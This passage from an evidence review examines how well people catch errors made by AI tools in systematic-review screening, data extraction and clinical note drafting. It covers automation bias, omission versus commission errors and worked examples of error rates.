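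The design lacks a group that saw a human colleague's opinion. Teams hide colleagues' votes from each other because any visible vote might sway the next person, so part of the effect may not be specific to AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison in a different task. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed either to a person or to an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had given the score. An unduly harsh score resembles a wrong recommendation to exclude, although marking gives people a number to anchor on and screening usually requires only a yes or a no. Experiments that give screeners deliberately wrong advice are still rare, so this evidence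 from marking is useful.

### How often people are wrong without AI

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual baseline for human screeners. Wang and colleagues analysed 329,332 decisions by 86 reviewers on 139,467 records, taken from an American evidence centre's reviews in which two people had independently screened every abstract. They found that 10.76% of the decisions were wrong (95% confidence interval 7.43% to 14.09%).

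A decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the review's final list of studies. A screener who properly kept an unclear abstract for full-text review was therefore marked wrong if the full text ruled the study out. The definition also missed some wrong exclusions. If both reviewers dropped a relevant study, it never reached the final list, and both decisions counted as correct.

An overall error rate is a poor basis for judging an automated screening tool, although Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool with an error rate similar to people's may be good enough. The reviews finally included 5.48% of the records, so a person who excluded every record without reading it would be wrong about 5.48% of the time, half as often as the real reviewers.

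Separating the two kinds of error is more useful. Sensitivity is the share of eligible records that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible records that the screener drops. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020), a randomised trial with crowd participants, reported a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2% for one screener, and 97.5% and 68.7% for two screeners together.

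Together, the two people missed 2.5% of the relevant studies; they would have missed 1.8% if their misses had been independent. A second screener therefore helps much more than a second extractor seems to. It also means more full texts to read, because records that either person wrongly keeps tend to go on to full-text review.

*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected three earlier studies of experienced and student reviewers, in which the sensitivity of single reviewers ranged from 47% to 90%. Pairs missed at most about 1% of eligible studies. A team that replaces one member of a pair with an AI is giving up a good method, and the question is how much of the second person's benefit remains.

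### Why a wrong exclusion costs more

Suppose that a search finds 5,000 records, of which 100 are eligible, and that an AI screens them with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI includes** | 95 | 490 | 585 |
| **AI excludes** | 5 | 4,410 | 4,415 |

The AI makes 495 errors, a rate of 9.9%, slightly lower than that of the reviewers Wang and colleagues studied. Nearly all are wrong inclusions. Of the 585 records it includes, 490 (84%) don't belong in the review, so a person who reads its inclusions will soon learn to distrust them. Only 5 of its 4,415 exclusions are wrong, or one in 883, so a person could read exclusions for two days without finding an error.

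Wrongly including a record wastes time, because someone has to read the full text before removing it. But a wrongly excluded record usually isn't looked at again, and nothing in the finished review shows that it is missing. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring wrong inclusions, and applies the same reasoning to its own model. If the model had screened the studies before any person did, people would have had to read only 13.62% of the irrelevant ones, but would have missed 8.82% of the relevant ones.

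An AI's advice to exclude an abstract is more dangerous than its advice to include one. If a screener accepts a wrong recommendation to include, the mistake can still be caught at the full-text stage. But the screener is often the last person who could catch a wrong exclusion, and has just agreed with hundreds of correct ones. The low-prevalence effect may then add to the influence of the AI's advice.

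Wrong exclusions can be even rarer than in the example. Kataoka and colleagues tested their LLM on 16,645 records from five reviews of sepsis treatment, instructing it to include a study whenever in doubt. It wrongly excluded four records. It excluded at least 49% of the records in each review, so fewer than one in 2,000 of its exclusions was wrong. Because it included studies when in doubt, only 2% to 15% of its inclusions were right.

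A person could reread every exclusion to find the missed studies, but this would be slow and error-prone. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), an experienced reviewer took 1.04 minutes per record. At that speed, rereading the 4,415 exclusions would take about 77 hours, or 15 hours for each of the 5 missed studies. A person with the sensitivity and specificity of the single screeners in the crowd trial would find about 4 of the 5, and would also send about 900 irrelevant records on to full-text reading.

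Both estimates are rough. The irrelevant records that an AI excludes are probably easier to judge than average, so a person would bring back fewer than 900. The five missed studies are probably harder to judge than average, so the person might find fewer than four. Seeing the AI's verdict would probably reduce both numbers, so the check would look more efficient but catch fewer of the missed studies.

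Missing five out of 100 studies may hardly change a pooled result if the five are random, but it can matter a great deal if one of them is the largest trial or if the AI tends to exclude one kind of study.

### When the machine finds what people missed

People wrongly exclude studies too, and an AI can help catch some of these mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLMs on more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. In most of the reviews, at least two people screened the papers and agreed on their decisions before the models screened the same set. The researchers then examined the disagreements between the people and the models, along with the models' reasons.

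In four cases, the reviewers concluded that they had wrongly excluded a relevant paper. One of these papers, screened for a review of time pressure in software engineering, was about time pressure and improvisation in a software team. Both reviewers had excluded it, and both LLMs had included it. The reviewers changed their minds after reading the models' explanations, which may be a case of people deferring to an AI. But a mistaken change would have done little harm, since it only meant that someone would read one more full text.

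The models' wrong exclusions were far more common. Mäntylä and colleagues classified 108 disagreements, and in 45 of them a model had excluded a paper that people had good reason to keep. If the models had screened first and people had always deferred to them, the reviews would have gained 4 papers and lost up to 45.

Many of these exclusions would look right to a person checking them. The models often dropped papers whose abstracts didn't contain an expected term, and a checker who searches for the term will confirm that it's missing. For example, they dropped papers on why women leave open-source projects when the abstracts didn't use the word "participation". Human reviewers had kept such papers because they understood what the study was about or wanted to see the full text. In a medical review, these exclusions could introduce bias. If investigators leave disappointing outcomes out of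 their abstracts, a model that excludes studies for not mentioning an outcome will exclude more of the studies with disappointing results.

Other wrong exclusions were easier to spot. In the time-pressure review, one model frequently described a paper correctly but then gave the wrong decision, apparently because it mishandled a criterion containing "not". A screener who read the explanation could notice that it didn't support the decision, but would have no reason to object after seeing the decision alone.

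*Charting the Growth of Social-Physical HRI (spHRI)* (Mohan, Chen and Block, 2026), a review of robots that touch people for social purposes, used language models as a second check on a larger scale. Two researchers divided about 32,000 records between them, so only one person saw each. They kept 340 and excluded 31,580. Four small language models then screened all the records on a desktop computer, and the researchers reread only the 510 excluded records that all four models had marked as relevant. They chose 39 of these for full-text reading.

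A person needs 30 to 60 seconds per record, so rereading the 510 flagged records takes between four and nine hours, while rereading all the exclusions would take at least 260 hours. About one in 13 flagged records was worth keeping, so the rereaders had a much better reason to stay alert than someone looking for one error in 883 records.

However, the models probably left many of the reviewers' misses undiscovered. All four agreed on only 144 of the 340 papers that people had already kept, or 42%. If they detected the overlooked papers at the same rate, people had originally missed about 92, of which about 53 are still missing. The paper also gives the human reviewers a recall (also called sensitivity) of 100% after the rereading, apparently because it counts the 39 overlooked papers as wrong inclusions. By its own totals, the reviewers had found 340 of 379, or about 90%. That figure is based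 on abstracts, and some of the 39 may prove irrelevant at full text.

### Why it matters who decides first

A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Figalová and colleagues measured this for people and LLMs in a review of what people's gaze means to others. The review lead screened 1,131 records, four trained students each screened a share of them, and GPT-5.4 screened the full set in batches. The people finished before the LLM started, and the lead and the students didn't see each other's decisions. The table counts a record as kept if either member of a pair kept it.

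| Who screened | Eligible records kept, of 316 | Share of all records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead alone | 262 (82.9%) | 42.2% |
| Review lead and students | 310 (98.1%) | 57.2% |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 57.3% |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 296 (93.7%) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 (87.3%) | 48.5% |

Pairing the lead with GPT-5.4 worked nearly as well as pairing the lead with students, and required almost the same amount of full-text reading. The lead and GPT-5.4 missed the same 9 eligible records, the number expected if their errors were independent. Two runs of GPT-5.4 missed the same 40 eligible records, when independent errors would have produced about 9 shared misses. Running the same model again is therefore a weak substitute for having a person screen the records.

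*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* points out that reviewers gradually shift their criteria over a long session, whereas an LLM that processes each abstract separately isn't influenced by its earlier decisions. This may be one reason people and models make different errors.

The percentages in the table are probably too high. Figalová and colleagues could confirm a record's eligibility only if at least one of four initial screens, two by people and two by LLMs, had kept it, so the 316 don't include any eligible record that all four dropped. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 records that all four had dropped, and two of those 13 would have deserved a full reading. The lead also made all the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured the pairs that included the lead.

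In this study, the people and the model worked independently. If the lead had seen GPT-5.4's decisions first and been swayed by them, as people were in the guilt experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the two would have missed more of the same abstracts, and their combined result would have been closer to the bottom row of the table.

In the invented review of 5,000 records, the AI misses 5 of the 100 eligible studies. A person with a sensitivity of 87% who screens without seeing the AI's recommendations would keep about 4 of those 5. If their errors are independent and the team keeps every record that either one keeps, it loses fewer than 1 eligible study. Suppose instead that the person sees each AI exclusion before deciding, and therefore recovers only 2 of the 5. The team then loses 3, even if the person accepts every correct inclusion. That is worse than independent screening, but much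 better than the 13 that the person would lose working alone. A team with only one screener might sensibly accept that loss, especially since independent screening would produce a much longer list of full texts to check.

Letting the person decide first doesn't settle what to do when the AI disagrees. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* tested an older tool as second screener. The tool and the human screeners disagreed on 8% of abstracts, and another person settled each conflict, usually in favour of the human screener. This shows that people can overrule a machine, but this one was easy to overrule. It had marked only 2% of the abstracts as relevant, compared with 10% in the original review, so many of the conflicts must have been over relevant abstracts that it had rejected.

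Given the asymmetry, a safer rule is to let the AI add records but never remove them. If the person has excluded a record and the AI recommends including it, someone checks it again. If the person has included a record and the AI recommends excluding it, the record still goes to full-text reading. A persuasive but wrong recommendation can then waste the team's time, but it can't make a screener drop a study they had already found.

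This rule protects only decisions that people have made carefully. A screener who knows that software will reread the exclusions may read less closely. If the screener skims past a study and the AI also misses it, the study is lost, just as it would be if the AI had screened first.

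## Wrong entries and missing entries

A study that a screener wrongly excludes leaves no trace in the finished review, and a result that software omits from an extraction form can also disappear. Suppose a trial measured pain at 8 weeks and at one year. The checker can catch a wrong 8-week mean by comparing it with the paper, but if the draft has no row for the one-year result, the checker can confirm every entry and still approve an incomplete form.

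Accepting the wrong mean is a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion. Overlooking the one-year result is an omission error, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits.

### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in scenarios where they could make both errors. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so checkers' later accounts of what they verified may be unreliable.

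Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond, and the other half worked without automation. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave the wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be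 wrong.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall but much worse where it failed, like the cardiologists and radiologists who saw an AI's answer first. On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Doubting a machine in general evidently doesn't make people check it when it fails.

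A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some remedies. Students who learned about both errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events as the other students, even though they had been told to watch the gauges without waiting for a prompt. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member had a detectable effect on either error. The crew result is discouraging for teams that give two reviewers the same draft, though the added crew members also had multiplication problems to solve.

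A trained person can check a wrong instruction from the aid, but when the aid misses an event, the person has to remember to look without any cue. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the term makes training or new procedures look like the obvious cure, when they don't address all the causes.

### Wrong alerts and absent alerts in prescribing

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in a task closer to filling in a form. They asked 120 senior medical students to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients, each of whom had one unsafe medicine on their list. For three patients the software gave no alerts, and for three it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. For the other three it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers had told the students to double-check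 the alerts against a drug reference, which they could open at any time.

| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Misleading | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With misleading alerts, omission errors were more common than commission errors. But the students had already missed about half of the unsafe medicines without any software, so the misleading alerts added only 29 percentage points to the omission errors, compared with 57 points for commission errors. (The paper describes these differences as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more", but they are percentage points.)

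The error rates rose by different amounts, 29 and 57 points, partly because the first had less room to rise. The students spotted 51% of the unsafe medicines when working alone and 22% when an alert was missing, a loss of more than half. They prescribed 93% of the safe medicines when working alone and 36% after a false alarm, a loss of about three fifths. Relative to unaided performance, missing alerts and false alarms did similar damage. Omission errors were more common because the students already missed about half of the unsafe medicines when working alone.

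The experiment can't fully separate the two effects because the absent alert and the false alarm always occurred with the same patient. A student busy with the false alarm may have paid less attention to the rest of the list. Students could see from the false alarm which medicine to look up, and some overrode it after finding that the drug reference listed no such interaction. They had to suspect the unsafe medicine on their own because it triggered no alert.

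### Two faults, two ways of checking

Researchers who test extraction software often use "omission error" to mean that the software left data out. This usage doesn't separate the software's error from the checker's. The software can produce a draft with a wrong or missing entry, and the checker can then accept the wrong entry or fail to notice the missing one.

A person can find wrong entries by comparing each entry on the form with the passage it came from, which may take 2 minutes per entry. Nothing on the form points to a missing result, so the checker has to read the whole paper, including its tables, figures and supplements, and look for anything that should have been entered. That may take 30 minutes, whether the draft has ten gaps or none. Someone who works through the form entry by entry may check every entry thoroughly and never look for missing results.

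Some missing entries take less work to find. Suppose a trial assigned 240 people equally to a high dose, a low dose and a placebo, but the draft contains only the high dose and the placebo. Those two groups add up to 160, so a checker who compares that with the 240 people randomised will see that a group is missing. To find a missing outcome or follow-up, the checker can instead compare the form with the methods section, which usually lists what the investigators measured and when. This is quicker than reading the whole paper, but it doesn't catch results that the methods section doesn't mention.

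Software may also write "not reported" in a field. A person who accepts this when it is wrong has followed a wrong suggestion, as with any other wrong entry. But checking it takes the same search as checking for a missing entry, because no single passage can show that a paper doesn't report something. If the number of dropouts is marked "not reported", a checker who searches for "dropout" may find nothing and think the entry is confirmed, because the paper uses the phrase "lost to follow-up" or gives the number only in a flow diagram saved as an image. The wrong entry can also distort the judgment of the trial's risk of bias, if someone takes it to mean that the investigators concealed how many people left.

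A missing entry can cause a whole study to be wrongly excluded. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) repeated a human review of the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer, using AI tools on Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform. At the full-text stage, an LLM searched 85 papers for information on each eligibility criterion, and the team included a paper only if the LLM found something for every criterion. Just 17 papers qualified, compared with 61 in the human review. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues point out that the LLM feature wasn't built for full-text screening. But under their rule, any information the LLM failed to find counted as absent from the paper, and anyone who accepts "not reported" without checking the paper makes the same assumption.

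### What drafts get wrong

In the same recent study, on average, 72.93% of the extracted items were correct, 13.35% were incorrect, 5.28% were incomplete and 7.92% were missing. Incomplete and missing items together were about as common as incorrect ones. Most of the small remainder needed a person to interpret it.

The proportions of wrong and missing entries depended on the kind of data. A quarter of the cost results were incorrect, which Wang-Silvanto and colleagues attribute to inconsistent cost reporting in papers. For patient characteristics, 8.93% of items were incorrect and 17.86% were missing. A checker with limited time would do well to compare the costs with their sources and read the paper's full description of its patients.

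These figures come from a single tool and topic. One person compared the output with the human extraction, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Astellas, a drug company, sponsored the study and employed several of its authors. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the team had presented results in 2025, so the software was not the latest.

In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials and found that missing entries were far more common than wrong ones. With a general prompt, 91% of the statistical results that Gemini extracted were right (its precision), but it found only 45% of the results it was supposed to extract (its recall). A person who checked every number Gemini had entered would have found few mistakes, but the form would still have lacked more than half of the results.

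Across all models and prompts, 87.8% of the errors were missing items and 10.3% were incorrect values, such as a control group of 32 people instead of 17. The rest were wrong units or descriptions that were too vague. Part of the imbalance comes from the general prompt, which didn't list the outcomes that the meta-analyses needed. With a prompt that listed them, Gemini's recall on statistical results rose to 76% and its precision to 95%. Across models and kinds of data, listing the outcomes raised recall by about 15 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one point. Asking a model to review its own work raised recall by only about 2 points. Listing outcomes reduces gaps with little loss of precision, but only for outcomes the team thought of in advance. These figures rely on grading by an LLM, which agreed with human graders on 96% of a sample of 900 items.

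Helms Andersen and colleagues compared Elicit with ChatGPT in July 2024 and separately counted invented or otherwise baseless data, which they called confabulations. These appeared in 4 of Elicit's 90 extractions and 3 of ChatGPT's. Five of the seven included a value that appeared nowhere in the paper, which a checker could catch with a simple search. The other two, a real number with the wrong label and a calculation based on the wrong numbers, are harder to spot.

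Missing data were more common than confabulations in both tools. Of the 24 faulty extractions, 17 lacked some or all of the data. The study's reported recall of about 90% is generous because it counts an extraction with one missing data point as a success. Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of 90 extractions, and ChatGPT in 76. Helms Andersen and colleagues reasonably regard a single gap as a minor inconvenience, since they propose using the AI alongside a person who has already extracted the data independently. But a checker who has only the AI's draft has no independent extraction to fill the gap.

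In August and September 2024, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit's output with human summaries of 20 trials, using seven fields per trial (*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, 2025). Elicit's answer was partly right but lacked important data in 45.7% of the comparisons, and it differed from the human answer or was wrong in only 4.3%. Its account of the treatment's effects was incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials. In 29.3% of the comparisons, Elicit supplied correct information that the human summaries had left out, though not all of it was necessarily useful.

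| Study | When the software was tested | Faults that were missing or incomplete data | Faults that were wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | 50% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | 88% | 12% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 2024 | 71% | 29% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2024 | 91% | 9% |

The shares differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Bianchi and colleagues judged a whole field at once, so one missing detail could make a long answer incomplete, whereas Li and colleagues scored items separately. Still, missing data made up at least half of the errors in every study. Missing data was also the most common error in the finished forms of Gartlehner's six working reviews, after people had checked them. Newer models may leave out less, but the 2026 test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also found that most errors were partly correct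 entries.

### How checking changes the mix of errors

In an invented example, the papers in a review contain 1,000 items that belong on the form. The software gets 50 of them wrong and leaves out 80. The checker catches 70% of the wrong entries but only 20% of the missing ones. They correct every error they find and introduce no new ones.

| Per 1,000 reportable items | In the draft | Caught | Left |
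|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Missing entries | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Total | 130 | 51 | 79 |

Missing items made up 62% of the errors in the draft and make up 81% of those that remain. The check worked reasonably well on wrong entries but hardly at all on missing ones. Of the items that should be on the form, 7.9% are still wrong or missing. Someone who audits the form by comparing a sample of its entries with the papers will find only about 1.6% wrong (15 of 936) and conclude that the form is excellent.

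In this example, raising the catch rate for missing items from 20% to 40% would remove 16 errors from the form, slightly more than the 15 that would be removed if the checker caught every wrong entry.

The two catch rates are assumptions, and the size of the shift depends on how far apart they are. In the prescribing experiment, students resisted 36% of the false alarms and found 22% of the unsafe medicines the software had failed to flag. With those rates, the checker would leave 32 wrong entries and about 62 missing ones, and missing entries would rise only from 62% to 66% of all errors.

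A wrong entry can also do more harm than a missing one. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation. If software enters a trial's standard errors as standard deviations, a simple meta-analysis that weights trials by precision gives that trial 100 times its proper weight. If software instead randomly misses the results of 20 of 100 equally large trials, the standard error of the pooled result rises by only about 12%.

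But software probably doesn't miss results at random. Li and colleagues found that it struggled most with information buried in the text or scattered across several paragraphs. If investigators put their successes in a table and mention a disappointing outcome in half a sentence, the draft will tend to include the successes and miss the disappointing outcome, and the pooled result will make the treatment look better than it is.

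## Clinicians checking AI-drafted notes and messages

Software now drafts some of doctors' paperwork, and doctors have to catch what it got wrong or left out, much like reviewers checking a pre-filled form. An ambient scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient, and an LLM turns it into a draft note for the doctor to correct and sign. Other tools draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, or replies to questions patients send through the clinic's website.

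### How signing a note differs from checking a form

The doctor who checks a visit note was there for the visit, which makes some errors obvious. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial AI scribes that recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor knows this is wrong without looking anything up, whereas a reviewer checking a trial's sample size has no memory of the trial and has to open the paper.

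Remembering the visit helps clinicians less when an error is plausible. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a clinic that used an AI scribe in Dutch. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). It also added advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had described their cancer history, an error that a tired doctor could easily sign off. Clinicians may also misremember the visit in a way that fits the draft, like the pilots who "remembered" supporting signs that had never appeared.

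Checking a discharge summary is closer to checking extracted data, because the source is a written record and the doctor who signs may not have been there for the whole stay. Checking a reply to a patient is more like checking a risk-of-bias judgement, since the right answer often depends on medical judgement and isn't written anywhere.

Clinicians are also short of time. TechTarget reports a concern that clinics will expect more work from doctors who use AI scribes, leaving them less time to check the notes. The doctor who signs a note is still responsible for all of it. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, regulators treat the clinician's check as the central safeguard, although automation bias makes it an unstable one. Responsibility alone probably doesn't make people check better, since telling pilots they would have to account for their performance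 made no significant difference.

### Four errors in eighteen drafts

The most direct measurement comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

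- a misspelt medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five noticed the problem with the advice about the child. One doctor caught all four.

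Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 4 doctors must have edited each draft and still left the error in. Someone looking only at a log of edits would have counted those doctors as active checkers.

A catch rate of about a third is within the range estimated for people verifying a colleague's form in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial. About one entry in five was wrong in that trial, and 22% of the drafts were faulty in this simulation. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors relaxed because most drafts were fine. If so, they might relax further in a clinic where the drafts are better. But no real patient was at risk in the simulation, and a doctor who knew the child might have worried sooner.

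The doctors had a draft for every message, so the results don't show how many errors they would have made without one. A doctor writing from scratch couldn't have copied the draft's misspelling, but might still have given the same outdated vaccination advice or suspected a stomach bug.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful and 90% said they trusted them. Eighty per cent agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but trusting the drafts in general doesn't help a doctor find the four flawed ones. Only two doctors did not express trust, which is too few to show whether sceptics checked better.

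Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people find missing entries harder to catch than wrong ones, but the study was so small that even a difference of 15 percentage points could have gone undetected. The omissions were also easier to find than a missing outcome in a trial report, because the doctors had the patient's message in front of them and didn't need to search a long document. A doctor who read the message carefully and asked what was wrong with the child had a fair chance of noticing an omission.

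### When replies come to resemble the drafts

An earlier experiment found that drafts change the content of doctors' replies. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston in 2023 first answered invented patient messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160.

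Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies did not differ detectably in content from GPT-4's drafts, but they clearly differed from the replies the doctors wrote alone. The drafts contained more explanation and self-care advice, while doctors writing alone more often told patients to come in.

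Agreement between doctors also rose, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) going from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the AI's assessment of the patient as well as its wording. That is plausible, but the doctors' instructions also encouraged them to keep the AI's content. They were asked to make the drafts acceptable, so they had no reason to delete harmless advice, even if they would never have written it themselves.

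The higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two people who edit the same text tend to agree whether or not the text is correct.

The doctors judged that the unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of these risks remained after editing, so the experiment is better evidence of anchoring than of how many errors doctors catch.

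In real clinics, doctors can ignore the draft and often do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In three of those with live systems, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts at first. In one, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing, far below the share that doctors sent unedited in Biro's simulation.

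The simulation may overestimate how often such errors reach patients, because a dangerous draft does no harm if nobody uses it. But clinicians may discard a draft because it is too long or has the wrong tone, without noticing a medical error in it. Unused drafts also offer less protection as clinicians use more of them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a hospital working in a language other than English, clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they used it but spent longer reading, so they saved no time overall.

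### Errors that remain after a doctor's edits

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Each of 100 admissions had one version written by the patient's doctors and another by an LLM tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A junior doctor read the patient's record for 10 minutes, then had 3 minutes to improve each version without knowing whether the doctors or the tool had written it.

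Senior doctors, who also didn't know the source, then compared the edited versions. Two of them rated each pair, for a total of 200 ratings. They judged that the doctor-written version had fewer invented or wrong statements in 26% of the ratings and the AI version had fewer in 9.5%, and they saw no difference in the other 64.5%. Most of the differences were slight. The edited AI versions were more complete, though, so a hospital might reasonably prefer them despite the extra errors.

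Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. The ratings fit that explanation, but the AI drafts may have contained more false statements before clinicians edited them. The researchers would need to count the false statements in the unedited drafts to tell these explanations apart.

The editors didn't know which version the AI had written, so they couldn't have deferred to a draft because it came from an AI. Removing the "AI" label from a draft may therefore do little to stop such errors from getting through. Three minutes is also very little time to check a summary against the record of a stay that averaged nearly six days.

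The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the text in the AI versions and 44.8% in the doctors' versions. Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI versions were better. The AI versions may have been better organised, but they still had more false statements after editing, so lighter editing is a poor measure of accuracy. One of the researchers worked for Epic, which makes the tool. The team says newer versions of the tool link each fact to its source in the record.

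*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advice rather than AI drafting. It examined 1,469 consultations from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Clinicians wrote their own notes, then asked GPT-4o for comments on the diagnosis and treatment. A panel of doctors judged that 115 of GPT-4o's responses contained harmful recommendations. The clinicians appeared to have followed 25 of these responses fully and 42 partly, and had not acted on the other 48.

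The clinicians therefore kept the harmful advice out of the final record in 42% of cases. Across all the consultations, they changed their notes in response to the AI only 38% of the time, so harmful advice seems to have influenced them more than other advice did. Part of this difference may come from how the panel counted, because the faults in 37 cases included leaving out an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician can "follow" an omission by doing nothing. In 118 consultations, the AI's advice reduced a risk already present in the clinicians' notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

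People sometimes correct drafts very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But mistakes in this older kind of software, which types out what a clinician dictates, are probably easier to spot than an LLM's, because a misheard word often makes the sentence odd, while an LLM can write a false sentence that reads well. The crowd workers who checked emissions figures also did best on garbled numbers.

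### Errors in drafts and records of editing

Many studies of AI scribes count errors in drafts that no clinician has reviewed, and most don't measure the errors that remain after review. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found that between 28% and 97% contained an error, depending on the standard used. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites another study that found at least one error in 70% of draft notes. Because these figures describe notes before doctors check them, patients' final records could be much better.

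Checkers can look for the kinds of details that AI scribes tend to leave out. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, these were most often patients' social circumstances, the symptoms they reported and normal findings. A doctor can restore these from memory soon after the visit, but another reader usually can't. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received an AI-written discharge summary. It listed the patient's medicines but left out the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The summary read well, and only someone who knew what it should contain would notice the gaps.

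Other studies examine the edits clinicians make, which can't show the errors that nobody noticed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined changes to notes from 200 visits. The edits most often concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned style, so these clinicians were plainly reading for content. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability said they put more effort into corrections, which suggests that responsibility can matter when the consequences are real.

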